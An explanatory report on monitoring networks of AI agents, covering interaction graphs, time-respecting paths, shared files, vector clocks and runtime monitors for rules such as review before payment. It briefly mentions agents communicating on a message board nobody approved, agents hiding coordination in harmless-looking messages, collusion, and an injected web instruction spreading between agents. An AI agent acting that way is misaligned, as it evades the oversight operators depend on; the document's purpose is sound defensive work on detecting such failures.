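# Monitoring the Safety of Interacting AI Agents: Who Communicates with Whom, and When

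## Agent networks and what monitoring them means

An agent network is a group of two or more AI agents that can affect one another, either by sending messages or through something they share, such as a file. Companies use these networks to split up programming jobs, for example, or to pass a customer's question from a general agent to a specialised one. Monitoring an agent network means recording what the agents do and judging, while they work or afterwards, whether anything unsafe has happened. Some dangers can be seen in a single agent's actions, such as deleting a database. Others depend on who sent what to whom, and when. For example, an approval may be an ordinary message in itself but dangerous because it was sent before the reviewer received the plan.

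### Agents, messages and shared objects

The agents discussed here run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, acts using its tools, observes the result and repeats. Ordinary software, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, and feeds the results back to the model. Many copies of one agent design can run at once. Each copy has its own context (the text the model is working from) and counts as a separate agent, so ten copies of one coding assistant working on the same project make a network of ten agents.

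A message is text or structured data that one agent sends to another. To delegate is to hand another agent part of a task, sometimes with some of the sender's permissions. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, delegates the parts to worker agents and assembles their results. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) instead uses "orchestrator" for the code that runs a single agent's loop.

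Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages, through shared objects such as files, caches, web pages and common memory. Information passes between agents when one writes to a shared object and another later reads it. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of privacy leaks, lists messages between agents as one of seven channels by which information can leave an agent's private context. The other six are the final answer to the user, the arguments of a tool call, the result of that call, shared memory, visible reasoning and logs, and the artefacts that the system produces.

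A check on the final answer alone can therefore miss many leaks. In 100 scenarios per model, the benchmark *AgentLeak* (2026) almost never found secrets in the final answers of the five models it tested, but it found them in internal channels more than 60 per cent of the time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, the rate was 74 per cent in tool inputs and 85 per cent in logs. These rates measure exposure rather than harm, since a secret in a log harms nobody until someone reads it.

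Shared objects matter because many agent networks form without anyone designing them. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and concluded that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents on purpose. The main exception was programming, where commercial tools start worker agents to handle parts of a job. But agents acting for different employees did encounter one another in shared documents, calendars and codebases. Reid and colleagues consulted few people (the acknowledgements name ten), and the situation is changing fast. Networks can also form against their operators' wishes, as OpenAI found in July 2026, when its agents exchanged messages on a board that nobody had approved.

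### Watching agents and watching interactions

An agent's transcript is the record of its messages, its tool calls and, if the operator keeps it, its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. A trace is the time-ordered record of events in one run of the whole system. (Reid and colleagues call one agent's record a "trace" and the combined record a "system trace".) A monitor, which can be a program or a person, reads the trace and judges whether some property holds, for instance that no payment goes out before a review.

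Traces differ in what they contain. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish between logging individual calls to models and tools, logging a run as a connected whole, and logging communication, which covers messages, task handovers and exchanges under a protocol. By their criteria, a system that stores every local model call and tool call still lacks a communication log unless it also records what agents sent one another. They conclude more generally that a detailed log may not be sufficient evidence.

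The simplest arrangement gives every agent its own monitor, which reads that agent's transcript and raises an alarm if the agent misbehaves. This catches the deleted database but has trouble with harm that builds up in small steps. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, the same model answered ten factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is no guide to current models, and part of the loss is probably omission, since a version for teenagers can drop a detail without falsifying it. The experiment still illustrates the difficulty, because a monitor that compared each version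 only with the previous one could find every change tolerable and never measure the total loss.

Reid and colleagues argue that failures in agent networks cannot always be broken down into failures of individual agents, so governance should address the system of agents and the links between them. Monitors on single agents are still needed, because many network failures begin as one agent's error and then spread. Monitoring the interactions as well requires different records.

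### An example with four agents

Suppose that a company runs four agents to buy supplies. Agent A reads the web, agent B plans, agent C reviews plans and agent D can make payments. In one run, the following happens:

| Minute | Event | Movement of information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C sends D an approval | C → D |
| 2 | B sends C the plan | B → C |
| 3 | A sends B its findings | A → B |
| 4 | D writes to a shared file | D → file |
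| 5 | A reads the shared file | file → A |

In an interaction graph, each agent is a node, and an arrow, or directed edge, runs from sender to receiver. The graph's shape, such as a chain or a star, is called its topology. Drawn without times, the three messages form the chain A → B → C → D. The chain appears to show good practice, with research feeding a plan, a reviewer checking the plan, and the paying agent getting permission only after that.

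The times rule this reading out. C approved at minute 1, before receiving the plan at minute 2, and B had already sent the plan when A's findings arrived at minute 3. Information can only follow a time-respecting path, a route on which each step happens after the one before it, so nothing A found could have reached D through these messages. The longest such path, which does not appear in the chain, runs from C's approval through D and the shared file to A.

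Separate monitors would notice some of this. C's transcript contains an approval followed by a plan, so a monitor that reads C and has been given the rule "review first" could raise an alarm. B's transcript contains a plan sent before the findings came in. But D's transcript shows only that the reviewer, who has the authority to approve, has approved. A monitor placed on D because D can move money would therefore find nothing wrong. Someone has to compare the transcripts of B, C and D on a common clock to establish that a payment would rest on neither the research nor the review. The link from D back to A is even harder to spot, because only a file name connects the write in D's transcript to the read in A's. If A treats the file as outside information, an error by D can reach B in the next round as a research finding.

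### The intended, the recorded and the actual graph

The same system has three graphs, which can differ. The intended graph contains the interactions the designers allowed, the recorded graph contains those in the logs, and the actual graph contains those that took place.

Suppose the designers in the example intended the chain from A to D, and the company logs only messages. The recorded graph then matches the intended one exactly, so an automatic comparison of the two would pass. But the actual graph also connects D to A through the file, which turns the chain into a loop. If the company had also logged file access, the record would have included the loop and the comparison would have correctly failed.

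Different mismatches between the graphs call for different responses. A recorded edge that the designers never intended means that the agents have departed from their design or that the design document is out of date. An intended edge that never occurs may be a review that nobody carried out. An edge that occurred but was not recorded can be recovered only if it left some trace elsewhere. Conversely, the log can show a message that the recipient never read.

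Gaps in the record can also make safe conduct look unsafe. C may have read the plan in an unlogged folder before minute 1, in which case the approval was sound. The log establishes only that C did not get the plan in time through the recorded messages. A verdict about the actual graph requires an argument that the record is complete, which is often the weakest part of the case.

How complete monitoring can be depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments without a central authority. A single organisation can in principle log everything, though its customers will see none of the messages between agents. When the agents belong to different organisations, each party observes only its own side of the exchange, according to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey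 of privacy in language-model agents. On the open web, there may be nobody who can assemble a full record.

### Where the question comes from

Computer scientists were studying groups of communicating machines long before language models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) names several relevant older fields. Work on distributed systems in the 1980s produced Byzantine fault tolerance, which lets a group of computers agree on a result even if some malfunction or send false information. Cryptographers developed ways for several parties to compute something together without revealing their inputs. Network scientists studied how failures spread through highly connected graphs, and researchers on multi-agent systems studied programs that negotiate, compete and learn from one another. Earlier security frameworks for multi-agent systems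 mostly assumed that agents followed explicit rules and exchanged messages in a fixed format. Agents built on language models write to each other in free text, which makes them adaptable but makes it much harder to specify which messages are permissible.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, who have revised their text since 2025, define multi-agent security as the study of security challenges in systems where two or more autonomous agents interact directly or by modifying a shared environment. The definition covers threats that arise or grow through interaction, methods of defence, detection and governance, and trade-offs between security, performance and coordination. It also covers the design of secure protocols and environments, and the points where agents deal with people and institutions. Monitoring falls mainly under detection, which is a small part of this very broad field. The definition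 matters here mostly because it treats the shared environment as a channel and interaction as the object of study.

Their central claim is that security does not compose, meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They add that even an observer who sees all the communication may miss the problem, because agents can hide coordination in messages that look harmless. They describe the paper as anticipatory, and it concentrates on threats that such systems make possible but few people have yet observed. It supports the conclusion that these failures can occur but offers little information on how often they do.

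Hammond and colleagues had sorted the risks in February 2025. Their taxonomy has three ways to fail: agents with the same goal miscoordinate, agents with different goals come into conflict, or agents collude where people want them to compete. Behind these lie seven risk factors, which overlap and which the taxonomy does not present as exhaustive:

- information asymmetries: agents hold private information, which can lead to miscoordination, deception and conflict;
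- network effects: small changes in the agents or their connections change the behaviour of the whole group dramatically;
- selection pressures: training, and the choices of those who deploy and use agents, favour undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another produce feedback loops and unpredictability;
- commitment and trust: agents that cannot make credible promises miss out on mutual gains;
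- emergent agency: a combination of harmless systems acquires goals or capabilities that none of them has alone;
- multi-agent security: new kinds of attack and vulnerability appear.

The four purchasing agents can go wrong without any ill will. They share a goal, but D does not know what C read, and that information asymmetry is enough. Network effects bear most directly on monitoring. Hammond and colleagues observe that a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to harm globally. They recommend monitoring networks as a whole by tracking how often AI systems deal with each other and with people, whether clusters form, and which agents become central. They leave open how to do this when part of the network is unrecorded.

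Some specialists regard the area as a priority. For their *Expert Survey* of research on AI reliability and security, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 rated topics in their own fields for importance and tractability. The six topics on multi-agent interaction ranked 7th, 8th, 11th, 16th, 17th and 18th among the 76 with enough ratings. Only four to seven self-selected respondents rated each of the six, so the ranking cannot establish the subject's priority relative to others.

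The evidence on monitoring comes from proofs, controlled experiments, system logs and field observations. Proofs can establish exactly what a monitor could detect from a given record, provided that their assumptions hold. Controlled experiments can show that changing the topology or planting an error causes a particular outcome, but usually in small networks on artificial tasks. Logs of working systems come from real use but include only what the operators chose to record. In the field observations of 2026, investigators of the OpenAI message board worked from internal records, whereas outsiders who study agents on public websites see only what the agents left there and must infer who wrote it. Both kinds of observation can establish that agents communicated in ways their designers had not planned, but neither can show how often this happens without a count of the runs in which it did not.

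## Ways to represent who communicates with whom and when

A monitor for an agent network usually works on a graph built from the trace, so it cannot detect what the graph leaves out. The simplest graph records only which agents are connected. Richer graphs add the times of messages, the kinds of connection, the content that passed, and the files through which agents affect one another. Each addition requires more storage and computing. It also requires the operator to have recorded the information, which is harder to meet.

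### The static graph

A static directed graph is an interaction graph drawn without times. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOC*, use it to describe networks of language-model agents. An adjacency matrix holds the same information as a table with one row and one column per agent. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge runs from i to j, and 0 otherwise. For the three messages in the purchasing example, the matrix M is:

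| From / to | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the matrix by itself finds the indirect connections. A nonzero entry in M² marks a two-step route from one agent to another, and a nonzero entry in M³ marks a three-step route. Here M contains A→B, B→C and C→D, M² adds A→C and B→D, and M³ adds A→D, making six ordered pairs in which the first agent can reach the second. Guan and colleagues use these powers to find which agents are one, two or more steps upstream of a given agent.

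Papers differ on whether a matrix's rows or columns stand for the senders. In *INFA-Guard* (2026), a 1 in row i and column j means that agent j sends to agent i. If a program written for the opposite convention reads this matrix, every arrow is reversed, and the source of a contamination appears to be its victim.

A static graph is very easy to build because the system's configuration usually lists who may send to whom. This gives the intended graph, while the recorded graph has to be built from the logs. Both discard the times, order and content of the messages. Labelling each edge with how often the agents used it does not restore the order. *Causality-Driven Slow-Down and Speed-Up of Diffusion in Non-Markovian Temporal Networks* (2013) gives an example of two four-node networks observed over 27 time steps. Each edge occurs equally often in both networks, but the contacts happen in a different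 order, so the routes along which anything could have spread also differ.

### Snapshots and lists of timed events

The obvious way to add time is to divide the run into windows and draw one static graph, or snapshot, for each, giving a sequence of adjacency matrices M₁, M₂, …, M_T. Snapshots need only coarse timestamps, and they suit systems whose agents take turns in rounds. They discard the order of events within each window, so long windows lose much of the order, but short windows leave most of the matrices nearly empty.

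A list of timed events avoids the need to choose a time window. Holme and Saramäki prefer this form in their review of the field, *Temporal Networks* (2011). They call it a contact sequence, which is a set of triples (i, j, t), each recording a contact between i and j at time t. For agents, the contacts have a direction, so i is the sender and j is the receiver. If a connection stays open, as when two agents share a live session, a start time and an end time replace t. If delivery is slow, a fourth entry gives the delay.

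The list grows with the number of messages, not the number of possible pairs of agents, so it stays small for large networks in which most pairs never communicate. Its main drawback is that it requires accurate timing. It also leaves out what the messages contained and what happened inside an agent between receiving one message and sending the next.

### Time-respecting paths

A temporal graph is an interaction graph whose edges have times. Holme and Saramäki allow successive steps on a time-respecting path to have equal times, which matters when timestamps are rounded. If the purchasing company's log rounded all five events to the same ten minutes, their rule would accept every route in the static graph. The counts below require each step to be strictly later than the one before.

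Reachability behaves differently once time counts. In a static graph, if A reaches B and B reaches C, then A reaches C. In a temporal graph this can fail, as it does when B sends its plan before it hears from A. The table lists which agents each of the four purchasing agents could have affected, or what Holme and Saramäki call its set of influence:

| Starting agent | Static, messages only | Temporal, messages only | Static, with shared file | Temporal, with shared file |
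|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | B | B, C, D | B |
| B | C, D | C | A, C, D | C |
| C | D | D | A, B, D | A, D |
| D | none | none | A, B, C | A |
| Ordered pairs | 6 | 3 | 12 | 5 |

With messages alone, the static graph has six pairs in which one agent can reach another, and the temporal graph has three. Adding the shared file turns the chain into a loop, so in the static graph every agent can reach every other and the count rises to twelve. Only five of those pairs have a path that follows time order: A→B, B→C, C→D, D→A and C→A. The path from C to A goes through D and the shared file.

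Suppose A picked up a malicious instruction from a web page just before minute 3. An investigator using the static graph would have to examine B, C and D. The temporal graph limits the search to B, because B had already sent its plan when A's message arrived. Suppose instead that A starts to behave oddly after minute 5, and the investigator wants to trace the cause. The static graph of messages shows no agents upstream of A, so the investigator would probably blame the web. Adding the file and the times shows that C and D could have affected A, but B could not. The agents that could have affected A form its source set.

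Leaving out the times therefore adds false suspects, and leaving out the file misses real ones. These errors can offset each other when we only count pairs. The static graph of messages gives six pairs and the full temporal graph gives five, but only three pairs appear in both.

Every such statement also needs a time window. If D became contaminated only after minute 4, it could not have affected anyone by minute 5. If the run continues and A writes to B at minute 6, C and D can reach B as well. Adding an event can create time-respecting paths but never removes any, so a record with correct times but missing events gives a lower bound on who could have affected whom.

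Lentz, Selhorst and Sokolov (2012), in *Unfolding accessibility provides a macroscopic approach to temporal networks*, give a formula that finds all reachable pairs from the snapshots:

P = (I ∨ M₁)(I ∨ M₂) … (I ∨ M_T)

Here ∨ means "or", and the multiplication treats every nonzero result as 1. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents memory, because information that reaches an agent in one window can stay there until the agent sends something later. Without I, the formula would include only paths along which information is passed on in every window. Multiplying out gives terms such as M₁M₂, which contains a pair of agents only if the first sent to some agent in window 1 and that agent sent to the second in window 2.

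With one-minute windows, the formula returns the five pairs in the table. Three-minute windows put all the messages into the first snapshot and both file events into the second. Because the formula allows only one step per snapshot, it then misses D→A and C→A and returns only three pairs. A program that allows several steps within a window returns nine pairs, four of them false. The windows have to be short enough that no information passes through two agents within a single window, which is difficult to guarantee when agents reply within seconds.

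### How far static graphs overstate reach

Lentz and colleagues define causal fidelity as the number of reachable pairs in the temporal graph divided by the number in the static graph. In the purchasing example, it is 3/6, or 0.5, for messages alone and 5/12, or about 0.42, with the file, not counting each agent's trivial connection to itself. *Modelling control strategies against Classical Swine Fever* (2021), a paper on pig movements in Ecuador, uses the inverse, called causal error, which is the factor by which the static graph overcounts reachable pairs. In the purchasing example, causal error is 2 for messages alone and 2.4 with the file.

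Lentz and colleagues measured fidelity in three real networks. It was about 0.99 for face-to-face contacts among 113 people at a three-day conference, recorded every 20 seconds, so almost all the pairs reachable in the static graph were also reachable in time order. It was 0.72 for trade between 89,745 German pig holdings and 0.38 for sexual contacts between 16,730 prostitutes and customers. In the sexual-contact network, the static graph therefore showed about 2.6 times as many reachable pairs as the contact times allowed. Contacts at the conference went both ways and were so frequent that more than 70 per cent of the possible paths were complete within a day. Most of the shortest paths in the sexual-contact network took more than two years.

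None of these networks consists of AI agents, but the contrast suggests where the times matter most. Agents that debate for many rounds, each writing to all the others, probably resemble the conference. A pipeline in which each agent hands on its work once is likely to score much lower if any handovers happen out of order. Holme and Saramäki accept that a static graph can be good enough, as it is for the Internet. Data packets cross it in seconds while its connections change slowly, so modelling the times of those connections would add little. Ten years later, in *A Map of Approaches to Temporal Networks*, Holme and Saramäki (2021) still held that leaving out time often leads to poor predictions.

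Fidelity is also an average over all pairs, so a network with a fidelity of 0.99 can still be wrong about the one pair an operator cares about. For example, the operator may only need to know whether anything from the open web could have reached the agent that makes payments.

### One node per agent per round

A time-unrolled graph gives each agent a separate node for every round, so "D in round 3" and "D in round 4" are different nodes. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) draws an edge from one agent's node to another's in the next round when the second agent uses the first one's response, and attaches to each node a numerical encoding of that agent's response. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also connects each agent to itself in the next round, which serves the same purpose as the identity matrix in the formula above. Both papers use these graphs to look for signs of errors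 or attacks.

All edges in the unrolled graph point forward in time, so every path follows chronological order, and ordinary programs for static graphs give correct answers on it. The graph can also record an agent's changing state. Yan and colleagues keep two versions, one of which stores only each agent's response and takes little computation to process. The other adds the messages the agent received, its memory and its tool results, which they consider necessary for tracing a contamination to its source.

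The number of nodes is the number of agents multiplied by the number of rounds, so 100 agents over 500 rounds need 50,000 nodes. A greater difficulty is that many agents do not work in rounds. A coding agent may send three messages in a minute and then run tests for an hour. Dividing its work into rounds loses the order of events within each round, as long snapshots do.

### Edge types and runtime objects

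All the graphs so far use the same kind of edge for a question, an order and a grant of permission. One way to distinguish them is to draw a separate graph for each type over the same agents. *An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators* (Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2026) defines a graph for each type of interaction at each time step, with a weight on every edge. The framework is built for a logic used to state rules about groups, and was tested on simulated vehicles and satellites rather than language models. For software agents, the types might be messages, delegation, permissions and file access.

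Sorting events by type takes extra work, because a person or program has to assign a type to each one. An analyst can also miss paths that switch from one type to another. In the purchasing example, C reaches D by a message and D reaches A through a file. Neither the message graph nor the file graph contains a route from C to A, so the analyst has to combine them to find it.

Nodes can instead represent things the agents produce. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses one node for each message, intermediate result, tool interaction or piece of retrieved evidence. Each node records its producer, time and content. An edge between two nodes means that the later one depends on the earlier one. Repeated exchanges become new nodes, so the graph has no cycles. A node's ancestors are everything it could depend on, and its descendants are everything an error in it could have affected.

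We can use this graph to answer the central question about the purchasing agents directly. C's approval has no recorded ancestors, so the record shows nothing that the approval was based on. The graph can also separate unrelated work. If C reviews 50 plans in a day, a temporal graph of agents connects each plan C has received to every approval C sends afterwards, whereas a graph of objects can connect each approval to its own plan only.

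It is hard to determine which objects depend on which. Software can record which files an agent opened, but a language model combines everything in its context when it writes a reply. An analyst can cautiously count the whole context as an input, but will then find that nearly every late object depends on nearly every early one. Guessing which inputs were relevant may leave out the one that carried the error.

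### Agents and the objects they share

A two-part graph represents shared files more naturally than a graph whose nodes are all agents. One set of nodes represents agents, the other represents shared objects, and edges run only between the sets. An edge from an agent to an object represents a write, and an edge in the other direction represents a read. For direct messages, the analyst can either add edges between agents or treat each message as an object with one writer and one reader.

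The alternative is to leave the file out and connect each writer directly to each reader. If 100 agents all read and write one file, this takes 9,900 edges, compared with 200 in the two-part graph. The resulting graph also doesn't show that a single file connects the agents, which an operator needs to know to cut the connection.

A two-part graph requires a log of reads as well as writes, ideally with version numbers. Suppose D writes to a file, B replaces the content without reading it, and A then reads the file. If the log has only times, the graph will contain a path from D to A, even though nothing D wrote was still there when A read the file. Making each version a separate node removes this false path. In *Token Coherence* (2026), a design for keeping shared documents synchronised, a central authority numbers each version as an agent saves it. These numbers are enough to put the changes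 to one document in order. When a change to one document depends on the content of another, the system may also need a record of which changes each agent had already seen.

### Order without a common clock

The purchasing example assumed that all four agents used the same clock. Agents on different machines, or in different companies, use clocks that disagree. Suppose the log records each message with the time on its sender's clock, and B's clock is two minutes slow. The plan B sent at minute 2 is now logged at minute 0, while C's approval is still logged at minute 1. Because the plan appears to come before the approval, an investigator would wrongly conclude both that the review was sound and that an error in the plan could have reached D.

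C's own transcript is enough to correct the mistake without a clock, because it shows that C sent the approval before the plan arrived. In 1978 Leslie Lamport used facts of this kind to define order in general. One event happened before another if the same agent performed both in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. As *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part V* (2026) summarises Lamport's relation, two different events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Concurrent events may have taken place hours apart, but no chain of messages connects them, so neither could have influenced the other through the messages considered.

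Vector clocks turn this definition into something a computer can track. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent in the network. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the rules. At every event an agent adds one to its own counter. It attaches the full list to each message it sends. On receiving a message, it also raises each of its other counters to the value in the message if that value is higher. For the purchasing agents, with the file carrying the list as a message would, the counters run as follows:

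| Event | Counters after it (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|
| C sends the approval | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| D receives the approval | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| B sends the plan | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| C receives the plan | 0, 1, 2, 0 |
| A sends the findings | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| B receives the findings | 1, 2, 0, 0 |
| D writes to the file | 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| A reads the file | 2, 0, 1, 2 |

When D writes to the file, its counters for A and B are zero, so nothing from the research or the plan has reached it. One event happened before another if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. Sending the approval and sending the plan are concurrent because each has a counter that is higher than the other's. The last row shows that A's state after minute 5 may depend on C and D but not on B. If the file did not carry the counters, A's list would read 2, 0, 0, 0 and would not show the possible dependence on C and D. This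 method requires every message to carry one counter per agent, and the software on all sides to pass the lists on correctly.

A log that orders events by when agents sent them can be misleading even if every timestamp is accurate. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a coding team in which one agent runs tests and another decides whether to merge a change. The tests pass and the merging agent receives the result. A later test fails, but the agent merges the change before the report of the failure arrives. In a log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the merge, so the agent appears to have ignored it. The merge may well need to be undone, but the agent had no evidence against it at the time, and the problem to fix is the slow report.

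A similar problem arises when a monitor collects the state of every agent while the system is running. If it copies B's transcript just before B sends the plan and C's just after the plan arrives, the combined record shows C holding a plan that nobody sent, and an investigator might suspect a forged message. A consistent snapshot avoids this by including everything that happened before each event it contains. Bollig calls such a portion of a run causally closed. It may include a sent message that nobody has received yet, but every message it shows as received also appears as sent.

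### Contact and influence

All these ordering methods establish what could have influenced what. An edge from B to C usually means only that software delivered a message from B to C. C's harness may have truncated the message to save space. If the text did reach the model's context, the model may have given it no weight, understood but rejected it, or agreed with it and done nothing.

Some graphs have a stricter criterion for drawing an edge. *PropGuard* draws a communication edge only if the receiving agent used the message for its next update. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes what happened, what influenced an outcome, and what evidence supports it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Two runs can also rest on the same evidence after quite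 different sequences of steps. Finding the cause of a payment therefore requires the record of influence, while checking whether the payment was justified requires the record of support.

The most direct way to measure influence is to change a message and run the system again. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites work that inserts a correct or an incorrect output from one agent and measures how the group's final decision changes. Because language models give varying answers to the same input, the researcher has to compare how often each decision occurs with and without the change, over many runs. An operator cannot easily repeat a run that sent real payments or emails.

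A long path is also weaker evidence of influence than a short one. Guan and colleagues point out that intermediate agents paraphrase and summarise what they receive, so omissions and biases build up with each step. To counter this, they pass an agent the original responses from further upstream along with its neighbours' versions. A wrong number may disappear in the first summary, but a short instruction to ignore the rules might survive several.

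Agents can also appear coordinated without influencing each other. Two agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake at the same moment, without any contact, because they had the same training. Conversely, an agent can influence another by staying silent. If D pays whenever C has raised no objection within an hour, C's silence affects what D does, but the graph shows no edge for it.

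A temporal graph is better at ruling out influence than at proving it. If the record is complete and contains no chain of messages in chronological order from agent A to agent D, then A's findings did not reach D. If there is such a chain, the investigator still has to read the messages to see whether they passed the findings on.

### Agents that appear, copy, forget or change names

Researchers who study temporal networks mostly assume a fixed set of nodes. Lentz and colleagues let the edges vary and keep the nodes constant, and Holme and Saramäki mention nodes that are active only part of the time but don't consider them further. The assumption fits agent networks poorly, because software can start a worker agent, copy it, clear its memory and shut it down within minutes.

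An agent usually gives instructions to any agent it creates, so the creation is an event with an edge from the creator to the new agent. Copying passes on more, because the copy starts with the original's context. Anything that could have affected the original before the copying could therefore affect the copy too. Tracing contamination requires an edge from the original to each copy, even if the two never exchange a message.

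Conversely, a reset keeps an agent's name but erases its context. Suppose the purchasing company clears D's context at minute 3, between the approval and the write to the file. C's approval can then no longer affect what D writes, so the path from C to A disappears and the five reachable pairs become four. In the formula from Lentz and colleagues, an analyst can represent the reset by changing D's diagonal entry in the identity matrix to 0 for that minute. If D keeps notes in a file and rereads them after the reset, some of the information survives, and the notes belong in the graph as a shared object. Many agents forget gradually, as their software shortens or drops old text. To represent this, an analyst can use the paths Holme and Saramäki describe with a maximum waiting time, after which information held at a node no longer counts.

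Renaming an agent causes errors in the record even though nothing changes in the system. If D appears in the log as "payments-2" from minute 3 onwards, a program that identifies agents by name will treat it as a new agent. The graph then loses the path from C to A, even though the information did travel. If a second agent reuses a name, the program merges the two agents into one node, and the graph gains paths that never existed.

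An operator that runs its own agents can fix this fairly easily by giving every running instance an identifier that is never reused, and by logging creation, copying, resets and shutdowns alongside the messages. Vector clocks then need a new counter for each instance. Outsiders cannot do this because they don't know which agents are running. Two account names on a public website may belong to two agents, one agent or a person, so outsiders can only estimate even the number of nodes in their graph.

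## Checking rules of interaction before and during a run

A temporal graph shows which agents could have influenced which others. To judge whether they should have, a monitor also needs a rule, such as "no payment goes out before a review". In runtime verification, a program checks a running system's events against a formally stated rule. If the designers have fixed the possible steps, a program can also check the intended graph before the system runs.

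### Safety and liveness

A safety property, such as "D never pays without an approval", states that something bad never happens. If D pays without an approval, the trace up to that moment proves the violation, because nothing later can undo it.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "C eventually reviews the plan". No finite trace can refute this property, because C may still review the plan later. A monitor can confirm the property when C reviews the plan, but it can never report a violation while the system is running. For "C eventually reviews every plan", a finite trace cannot confirm the property either, since another plan may always arrive.

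Operators can set a deadline so that a missing review can be detected during a run. "C reviews every plan within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a plan that has waited eleven minutes without review proves a violation. Operators can also define when a run ends and treat any review still outstanding then as a violation. Some requirements, called hyperproperties, concern sets of runs and need other methods.

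### Temporal logic and the three verdicts

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for statements about a sequence of steps. It adds a few operators to the usual "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→):

- G p ("always"): p holds at this step and every later one;
- F p ("eventually"): p holds at this step or some later one;
- p U q ("until"): q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before that.

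For example, G ¬pay forbids all payments, and G(plan → F review) promises a review for every plan. Rules about permission usually look backwards, so some versions of the logic add O p ("once"), which means that p holds now or held at some earlier step. Suppose the purchasing company wants the rule "D pays only after an approval that C sent after receiving the plan". In symbols:

G(pay → O(approve ∧ O plan))

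"Pay" means that D attempts a payment, "approve" means that C sends D an approval, and "plan" means that C receives the plan. Each step contains one event, so the inner O requires C to have received the plan before approving. Without this requirement, the rule would accept C's premature approval.

After each event, a monitor can give one of three verdicts. The rule is violated if every possible continuation of the trace breaks it, and satisfied if every possible continuation keeps it. Otherwise the verdict is "not yet known". *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out that the absence of a violation so far does not mean the rule is satisfied.

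### A monitor for the purchasing agents

A program can turn the rule into an automaton, a small machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when certain events occur. This rule needs four states. The table shows which state follows each event:

| Current state | C receives the plan | C sends an approval | D attempts a payment | Verdict in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
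| Waiting for plan | Plan received | Waiting for plan | Violated | not yet known |
| Plan received | Plan received | Approved | Violated | not yet known |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved | satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | violated |

All other events leave the state unchanged. Suppose that messages arrive at once and that D attempts a payment at minute 6, after the five events of the original example. The monitor then runs as follows:

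| Minute | Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C sends D an approval | Waiting for plan |
| 2 | C receives the plan from B | Plan received |
| 3 | A sends B its findings | Plan received |
| 4 | D writes to the shared file | Plan received |
| 5 | A reads the shared file | Plan received |
| 6 | D attempts a payment | Violated |

The approval at minute 1 has no effect, because C had no plan to approve. The monitor doesn't need to store the whole trace, since its current state contains everything about the past that matters to the rule.

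The automaton also shows a weakness in the rule. Once C has properly approved one plan, the verdict is permanently "satisfied", so an approval for a box of paper would cover every later payment. To fix this, the company can reset the monitor to its first state after each payment. If several orders are in progress at once, the company needs one copy of the monitor per order, and every event must include an order number.

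Ferrando states a general condition for what a monitor must observe. If it observes the same thing in two runs, the correct answer must be the same for both. A monitor on D alone fails this condition, because D's transcript is the same whether C received the plan before or after approving it.

The company also has to decide what happens after a violation. If the software blocks every payment while the monitor is in the violated state, D can never pay again, even after C has read the plan and approved it. Ferrando therefore distinguishes an attempt from a completed effect. A gate can refuse the payment at minute 6, stay in the state "plan received", and allow a second attempt after a proper approval, while a separate log records the refused attempt. Resetting the monitor after every refusal would be simpler, but it would erase the monitor's record that C has the plan, and in other systems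 it might erase the record that someone had withdrawn an approval.

### Checking the workflow before the run

Many toolkits for building agents require the developer to define a workflow graph. Its nodes are steps of work, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and its edges show which step may follow which. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a program that extracts this graph from four common toolkits and checks it without running any agent. It makes six structural checks:

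- the start leads to every exit;
- every step that the workflow can reach leads to some exit;
- only exits lack a next step;
- every edge out of a router, a step that chooses between branches, carries a condition;
- the workflow contains a human approval step, if the operator requires one;
- every tool step names its tools.

In one test workflow for sorting email, the developer forgot to connect the step that drafts ordinary replies to the step that sends them. The workflow sent urgent messages but silently failed to send ordinary replies. The program reports such a defect and a path that leads to it.

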